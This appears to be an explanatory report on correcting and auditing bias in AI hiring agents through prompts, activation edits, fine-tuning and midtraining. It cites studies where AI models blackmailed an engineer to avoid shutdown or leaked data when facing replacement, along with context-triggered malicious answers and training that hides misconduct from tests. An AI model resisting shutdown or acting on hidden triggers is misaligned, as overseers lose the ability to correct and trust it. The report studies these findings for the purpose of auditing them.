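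Across all their tests, the average remaining gap was usually below one point and always below 2.5. That is much better than any of the instructions achieved alone, but averaging over four instructions lets gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another, for an average of 0.7, although an employer would use only one of those prompts. However, both gaps could be chance, because each comes from about 222 pairs of applications. If the decision changed in 10% of the pairs, a test of that size could reliably detect only a gap of about six points.

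Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B chose 48% of white applicants and 59% of Black applicants for interviews. Afterwards, it chose 67% of both groups. If the edit had removed only the racial gap, the new rate should have been between 48% and 59%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain why the model chose more applicants from both groups. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, the edit changed interview rates by at most 1.8 points.

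### From names to colleges, and from paragraphs to lists

The edit is useful to an employer only if it works on applications unlike the texts used to build it. Karvonen and Marks tested this by removing the names and adding membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral both favoured the historically Black colleges by about 7.6 points. After it, Gemma favoured the mostly white colleges by about two points and Mistral by one.

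A college can signal prestige or region as well as race, so the gap may not have been entirely due to race. But the researchers had found the race direction in a separate dataset of invented people, and moving activations along it removed most of the gap. This is fairly good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college.

Nguyen and Tan had less success with a more elaborate edit. They searched Gemma 2B's activations for a set of dimensions that carried race, looking for ones where swapping the values between two applicants would change the decision as swapping their names would. They then replaced the values in those dimensions with their average over many applicants. On a scale where 0 means equal treatment of four racial groups and 50 is the maximum disparity, the score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 for college admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring.

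The admissions edit also worked on hiring decisions, where it cut the disparity from 7.3 to 2.7. But it failed when the researchers presented the same admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. The model's acceptance rate dropped from 41% to 4%, so the measured disparity shrank, but the model was useless. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, the edit did no better than averaging all the activations at that layer. Results with a small Llama model were even weaker.

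The results may differ from Karvonen and Marks's for several reasons. Their models had 12 to 27 billion parameters, while Nguyen and Tan's had two or three billion. They also edited one direction per trait throughout the model, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited 500 dimensions at a single layer, and only at the last position in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks derived their edit from synthetic paragraphs and applied it to real résumés, which is a demanding test, but the résumés all came from one occupation. An auditor would have to retest either edit whenever the firm changed its template.

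Researchers can also check an edit by examining the model's internal activations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains a new classifier to recover the sensitive trait from the edited activations, and another to test whether those activations are still useful for the task. If the first classifier succeeds, the activations still encode the trait in some form, and another prompt might bring the bias back even if the current decisions look fair.

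Pushing activations along such a direction can also reveal whether a model uses the trait. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) did this for gender and race in simulated court trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. The decisions often depended substantially on the trait, even where swapping words in the input showed little bias. An auditor could run this test before and after a correction, with the same access to the weights that the correction requires.

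### Tests on newer models

Later studies mostly confirm that a simple instruction is unreliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.162 points higher on a scale of 1 to 10. Telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender reduced the gap to 0.137, but the reduction was not statistically significant. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was significant only with the instruction. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better. Gerszberg and colleagues also found that two small changes to the prompt were ineffective against gender bias in hiring.

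Hoffstedde and colleagues also replaced the names with a placeholder. This inevitably removed almost the whole effect, because the applications differed only in the names, but GPT-4o then refused to evaluate 42% of them.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports gaps in the same direction as Karvonen and Marks found. On average, 20 models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white candidates. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often.

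The newest commercial models may have less of this bias to correct. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found no significant effect of demographic details on the scores or rankings that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave to job applicants. Changing those details altered the shortlist no more than rerunning the same applications did, though according to the study, this variation between runs can hide a bias. There seems to be no published test of Karvonen and Marks's edit on models of this generation. Outsiders couldn't run one on these two models because OpenAI has not released their weights.

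### Compared with changing a score's target

The correction of the health-care score replaced the outcome that the model predicted. An agent's owner has different options, with different requirements and checks.

| Correction | What it requires | How an auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| New target for a score | Records of a better outcome, the training data and the right to retrain | Compare the later health of people with equal scores |
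| Instruction to an agent | Control of the prompt | Submit matched applications in a sample of the agent's contexts |
| Edit to an agent's activations | The weights, example texts for each group and control of the software that runs the model | Submit matched applications, try to recover the trait from the activations, and test general ability |

Obermeyer and colleagues could judge the new score by how ill patients turned out to be, but matched applications show only whether a name changes the decision, not whether the agent chooses people who would do the job well. When Gemma-3 12B's interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67% of applicants, the test could not show whether its selections had improved. To find out, an employer would need records of how its hires performed.

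An edit to activations also covers only the traits someone chose in advance. Karvonen and Marks corrected for race and gender, each with two groups. Their edit has no direction for disability, and a midpoint between Black and white people may not be neutral for Asian applicants. They suggest future work could edit several dimensions at once to cover more groups. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends a different edit, which fixes the values of selected neurons in the model's final layer, to nationality, religion and profession. Its main evidence comes from a stereotype benchmark, which leaves open whether the method would change hiring decisions. A better health label does not require a list of groups, because it can help any group whose medical spending understates its illness.

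Finally, whoever corrects a scoring model usually owns it, whereas an employer that rents a closed model can change only the prompt. Karvonen and Marks could not apply their edit to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini for this reason. A supplier could build the edit into its product, but other customers may need the information it suppresses. A hospital's agent, for example, sometimes has to consider a patient's sex to make a diagnosis. The supplier would therefore have to offer the edit as a setting, and an auditor would have to check that the employer had switched it on.

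## Correcting behaviour by further training

An anti-bias instruction works only while it is in the prompt, and Karvonen and Marks's edit to the model's activations has to run every time the model does. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the correction stays in the model whatever prompt the employer writes. More people can fine-tune a model than can edit its activations, because OpenAI has let customers fine-tune models whose weights it keeps secret. However, it is hard to find out in which situations the correction applies.

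### What the examples leave open

To fine-tune a model, a trainer collects examples of inputs and the answers the model should give. The software calculates the loss, which is high when the model finds the desired answers improbable, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

New weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The trainer uses the gradient to adjust the weights so that the loss falls, and repeats this over many examples until the model's answers resemble the desired ones.

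The training formula has no term for race or fairness. Suppose a firm fine-tunes its agent on 1,000 pairs of clerical applications that differ only in the first name, Emily or Lakisha, with the same rating for both. The examples fit the rule "ignore race", but they also fit "ignore first names", "give otherwise identical applications equal ratings" and "ignore names when the application uses this form". A model that had learned any of these rules would pass a test on new pairs of the same kind. The rules lead to different ratings or rankings only when the agent has to rank 200 different people, or when a résumé mentions Howard University rather than having a distinctive name.

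Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that this can happen. They fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Someone who tested only the models' cheese preferences could easily have concluded that both had learned the same thing.

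### Training on cases close to the test

Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried to correct Claude's behaviour as an agent. In tests with invented ethical dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tools. The good behaviour Claude showed in chat had not carried over to its work as an agent.

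The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Size, in word fragments | Misconduct in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, in which the assistant resists the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with answers that discuss the ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
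| A larger set of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on the test. But Anthropic also used an automated behaviour audit that covered many other kinds of misconduct and did not resemble the training examples. Training on situations like the test did not reduce misconduct in this audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider training close to the test risky: it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such situations, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

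A bias audit is open to the same mistake. Researchers have published the names, résumés and question formats they use, and a supplier could fine-tune a model on thousands of similar pairs until the gap disappeared. The model would then pass a name test, but the result would not show whether its shortlists had changed. Developers can also tune a fixed score to pass a test, for instance by equalising selection rates across groups of last year's applicants. But a fixed score is used in only one way, so the adjustment at least changes decisions about similar applicants.

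### Failures that return with their context

A correction can also work nearly everywhere except in the context where the problem began. Fine-tuning a model on computer code with hidden security flaws can make it give malicious answers about unrelated matters, such as praising Nazis or offering dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent or repair this in GPT-4o by training it on ordinary, helpful conversations. They then asked it eight standard questions, such as how to make money quickly, both with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

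| Training | Malicious answers to standard questions | Malicious answers with the code layout |
|---|---|---|
| 20% flawed code, 80% ordinary conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% flawed code, 10% ordinary conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Flawed code first, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | About 0.1% | 0.41% |

Mixing in good examples hid the problem without removing much of it. Further training afterwards worked far better, leaving 0.41% of answers malicious. The evidence for that remainder is thin, since it is only about ten answers out of 2,400 (100 to each of eight questions from three copies of the model), and two of the questions account for most of the problem. But an unmodified GPT-4o gave no malicious answers, and a developer who used only the standard questions would have concluded that the repair was complete.

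The cue that triggers bad behaviour can be slight. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when someone mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were malicious when the trip was a fishing trip.

They also examined inoculation prompting, in which the trainer adds an instruction to the bad examples that makes the behaviour look requested, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. One set of examples led GPT-4.1 to answer as if it were Hitler when a question used a particular layout. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly suppressed this. But the persona came back almost every time when the prompt included that instruction, and at substantial rates when the prompt told the model never to adopt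 unexpected characters. Results varied widely between copies of the model, and a different inoculation prompt worked much better. Still, these results are a reason to test a corrected agent with the employer's own anti-bias instruction, since wording that resembles the training data may have an unintended effect.

There seems to be no published experiment of this kind with hiring decisions, but the situation could arise. Suppose a firm fine-tunes an agent on its own past decisions, and one department, which has its own application form, consistently marked down older applicants. The agent might treat applicants of all ages alike in general but mark down older ones who apply on that department's form.

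### Good examples with bad effects

Further training can make a model's answers worse even when objectionable examples have been removed from the training data. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They wrote 1,000 questions and answers about farming and animal breeding, where choosing animals by sex is normal, and removed the few answers that a judge model found objectionable. They fine-tuned four small open models on the rest and then asked 1,000 questions about equality between men and women, for example at work. The models gave unacceptable answers 0.6% to 3.4% of the time before the training and 29.2% to 51.1% of the time afterwards.

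The change barely showed up in general safety tests. On three widely used sets of questions, the models trained on breeding gave unacceptable answers at most 3.3% of the time, about the same as before. The damage appeared only on questions structured like the training examples.

The researchers' explanation starts from a simple property of the calculation. One step inside a model multiplies a list of activations *h* by a table of weights *W*. If training changes the weights by Δ*W*, then:

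Change in the output = h × ΔW

The same weight change, Δ*W*, applies to every question. If a question about choosing a ram and a question about choosing a manager produce similar activations, training on the ram question moves both outputs in a similar direction. When Bakman and colleagues made the activations for the two kinds of question less similar during training, the unacceptable answers became much less common in most of their tests, which supports this explanation.

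The size of the effect depends partly on the design. Another model wrote each test question to match a training question, and in a parallel experiment on privacy, rewording the test questions weakened the effect without eliminating it. The models were also small, with three to eight billion parameters. But a smaller effect also appeared with Dolly, a popular public training set. The team selected 391 harmless items about which of several options to prefer or avoid, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on these led to more unfair answers than training on 391 random items from the same set. One test question was which applicants to avoid if you don't want an unreliable employee, and the options included groups such as immigrants and single parents.

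Kleinberg and colleagues wanted auditors of scoring models to have access to the training data. That access would not have helped here, because an auditor who read all 1,000 breeding examples would have found nothing to object to.

In the privacy experiment, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples did not reliably help, but 50 good examples from the affected area returned the failure rate to its starting level. Good examples in the prompt worked nearly as well in most cases. A general reminder that appropriate behaviour depends on context had mixed effects and sometimes made things worse. Correcting the behaviour therefore takes few examples if the affected area is already known.

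### Teaching the reasons

The result from training on advice is the most encouraging in Kutasov and colleagues' study because the examples are so unlike the test. In each one, a user describes a dilemma, such as whether to weaken a safety rule at a power company, and the assistant discusses it with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate after training was 19% instead of about 1%, so the quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered much more than the subject.

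The team also trained models on documents about the constitution, written to resemble blog posts, articles and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. More varied training also helped, as the model's conduct as an agent improved faster when the team added descriptions of tools to chat exercises that didn't need them.

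Li and colleagues call this type of training "model spec midtraining". It comes between a model's initial training on text and its fine-tuning on conversations, and uses documents that discuss the rules the model should follow and the reasons for them. They tested it on two open models in scenarios where an agent learns that it may be replaced and could respond by leaking company data or endangering an employee.

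| Model | Misconduct at the start | After fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | After midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Midtraining and fine-tuning together reduced misconduct far more than either did alone. With enough fine-tuning data, though, Qwen3-32B's misconduct was near zero with or without midtraining.

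The researchers also compared ways of writing the rules. Models behaved better when five rules came with either explanations of the values behind them or detailed sub-rules than when the rules stood alone. Explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to justify breaking it. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. If the same holds for discrimination, a document on why an employer should disregard ethnicity would be better training material than a list of forbidden questions, but nobody appears to have tried it.

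### Why OpenAI found no benefit

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much less promising experiment. The researchers took a model the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million word fragments, in which an AI faces a choice and acts well. They trained a second copy on documents in which the AI acts badly, and a third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three in the same way on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

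The copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but not on tests less like them. In ordinary conversations, the copy trained on good conduct and the one trained on bad conduct did about equally well on most tests, and neither did worse than the copy without documents. On a test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad conduct did better than the one trained on good conduct. When the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

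The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict with Anthropic's results.

| | OpenAI | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Scenarios in which an AI acts well or badly | Discussions of the model's own rules and the reasons for them | Discussions of Claude's constitution, and stories |
| Training afterwards | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training | Conversations that demonstrate the rules | General conversations and, in some experiments, reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness |
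| Effect on agents | No significant difference | Misconduct down to 5% and 7% | Blackmail down from 65% to 19% |

The lack of safety training is probably important. OpenAI left it out deliberately to isolate the effect of the documents, and Li and colleagues found that documents did little without conversations that put the rules into practice. But the omission can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's stories reduced misconduct even when only general conversations followed. The content of the documents may also matter. A discussion of a model's own rules contains more about how that model should behave than a scenario about some AI in a data centre. The later training differed too, since Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers.

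No one has published an experiment that changes these features one at a time. The two companies also used different models and tests. On blackmail, the one scenario they share, OpenAI's copy trained on good conduct behaved better than the copy trained on bad conduct. A supplier that trains its model on documents about equal treatment therefore can't assume that this training will work or that its effect will last through the next stage of training.

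### Training against bias itself

Few of these experiments concern discrimination. *Debias It Yourself* (2026), by Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, is an exception. It takes five exercises from a programme that psychologists designed to help people break habits of prejudice, and turns them into procedures for a language model. In one, the model identifies a statement that relies on a stereotype, then describes in concrete detail a person who contradicts it. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on 500 examples of these procedures and 100 general examples.

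To test whether the training also reduced bias towards other groups, they trained a small Llama model on gender examples alone and tested it on traits such as race, religion and disability. Bias on these untrained traits fell by up to 14.8%. This is evidence that a correction can extend beyond its training examples, but even the largest reduction left most of the measured bias in place.

Training was also the weaker part of the method, producing only small and inconsistent gains on its own. The models improved much more when they answered first and then applied one of the exercises to their own answer, which an employer can arrange with a prompt and a second call to the model. In the main tests, models chose between stereotyped and neutral sentences, answered multiple-choice questions or worked out whom a pronoun referred to. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the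 models now handle social cues differently or have merely become better at producing answers that score well.

A study of rewriting, which leaves the model's weights alone, shows how easily a score can improve while the thing it stands for gets worse. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, took 660 pairs of messages about climate change, each with one version written for men and one for women. An index based on word lists measured how forceful each message was:

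Index = agency + certainty + 0.1 × commands

Simple word substitutions cut the average gap in the index between the two versions from 0.727 to 0.309. Two language models not involved in the editing then rated how much the versions differed in assertiveness, certainty, forcefulness and warmth, on a scale from 0 to 3. But the average rated difference had increased, by 0.053 for one model and 0.063 for the other. The same thing happened with messages for different age groups.

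These changes are small, and the model evaluators are not a reliable standard either. In a side study, their ratings agreed only weakly to modestly with a human reader's. But the index had the wrong sign, and more data would not have revealed that error. Edits did better when a separate model approved only those that reduced the rated differences, and the independent evaluators mostly confirmed the improvement. Islam concludes that anyone reporting a correction should use an evaluator that had no influence on it.

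### When every model receives similar training

Correcting bias on one trait can also worsen bias on another. *Monocultural Biases* compared ten open models from ten companies before and after post-training, which for most suppliers includes fine-tuning on conversations and some form of reinforcement learning. Each model chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers varied the name and graduation year of one applicant and recorded 121,600 choices from each version of each model.

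After post-training, the models were 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose applicants aged 45 to 58 over the competing candidate, compared with applicants aged 35 or under. Eight of the ten models moved in this direction. The changes for race and gender were smaller, and a few unusual models accounted for much of them.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate versions of its Olmo model, so the researchers could look for the training stage responsible. Before post-training, Olmo favoured Black applicants by 2.0 points and penalised older ones by 5.1. After fine-tuning on examples, the racial gap was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the age penalty had grown to 10.1 points. Later stages changed little. Someone auditing only for race would have seen an improvement and missed the larger age penalty. This is a single model, and its developers were not trying to correct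 a hiring bias, so the result shows that this side effect can occur but not how common it is. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* found a similar asymmetry between race and disability.

Post-training also made the models more alike. The researchers counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If the models had decided independently, like ten tosses of a coin, this would happen to about 1.1% of applicants. It happened to 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% afterwards.

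Most of that increase arose because the models had become better at judging whether skills and experience fitted the job, so they agreed more often about who was the weaker candidate. But their biases had also become more similar, with the average correlation between two models rising by 0.092. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the younger ones with the same qualifications.

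Discrimination by human employers varies widely between firms, so an applicant rejected for a bad reason at one firm can try another. If many firms rent models with similar training, the next firm may repeat the decision. An audit of a single firm's agent can measure the age penalty but not whether other firms' agents would reject the same applicants. The paper suggests that regulators run standard audits across firms, which would be much easier with software than with personnel departments because the regulator could send every agent the same applications. It also suggests that firms train on their own data instead of the same public datasets.

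### Checking a correction

For the health-care score, one check on held-out data provided much of the evidence needed. An agent requires a longer procedure because of the failures described above. Suppose a recruitment company's agent favours white applicants by three points in clerical jobs, and the agent's supplier has offered to remove the gap by fine-tuning.

1. Before training starts, set aside some job descriptions, instructions and answer formats, and keep them out of the training examples. Keep a copy of the old model as well, and run both versions on the same applications. Detecting a small change in the gap again takes thousands of pairs for each version. No employer can do this with managers, since there is no untrained copy of a manager to compare.

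2. Ask someone outside the training team to write a further test that the trainers never see. It should use a different task and measure. If the training examples were ratings of single applications under different names, the test could use whole shortlists or applications in different dialects.

3. Recreate the conditions of the old failure, with the original application form, wording and layout, and then try variations that share only some of those features. Do the same for contexts that resemble the new training examples, because good examples can cause failures next door.

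4. Test traits that nobody tried to correct, such as age and disability, and allow for the larger number of comparisons. Check the overall interview rate too, because a model that rejects everyone has no gap.

5. Repeat the tests after every update to the model, including updates that have nothing to do with hiring.

Step 3 may need many queries. If a failure occurs in 0.41% of answers, as in the repaired GPT-4o, the number of answers that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

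ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0041) ≈ 730

This applies to failures that are obvious from one answer. A small gap between groups takes a full matched test in the old context.

Step 5 is necessary even if every earlier test was perfect. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues prove that no test of a model's answers, however extensive, can guarantee its behaviour after further training. The reason is that two models can give identical answers with different weights. Take a model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn. Weights of 1 and 6 give the same answers as weights of 2 and 3, because both multiply the input by 6. Now let one training step increase each weight by 0.01 times the other, which is the form the gradient takes here:

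1.06 × 6.01 = 6.37

2.03 × 3.02 = 6.13

Two models that no outsider could have told apart have behaved differently after the same update. The researchers also built language models that passed standard safety tests and then misbehaved after one training step on harmless data. They trained those models to fail this way, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible, but not that ordinary updates often cause one.

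If the auditor finds a remaining gap in the first round and the supplier trains the model again using those results, the auditor also has to write some new applications for the repeat, because the ones that revealed the gap are now training examples.
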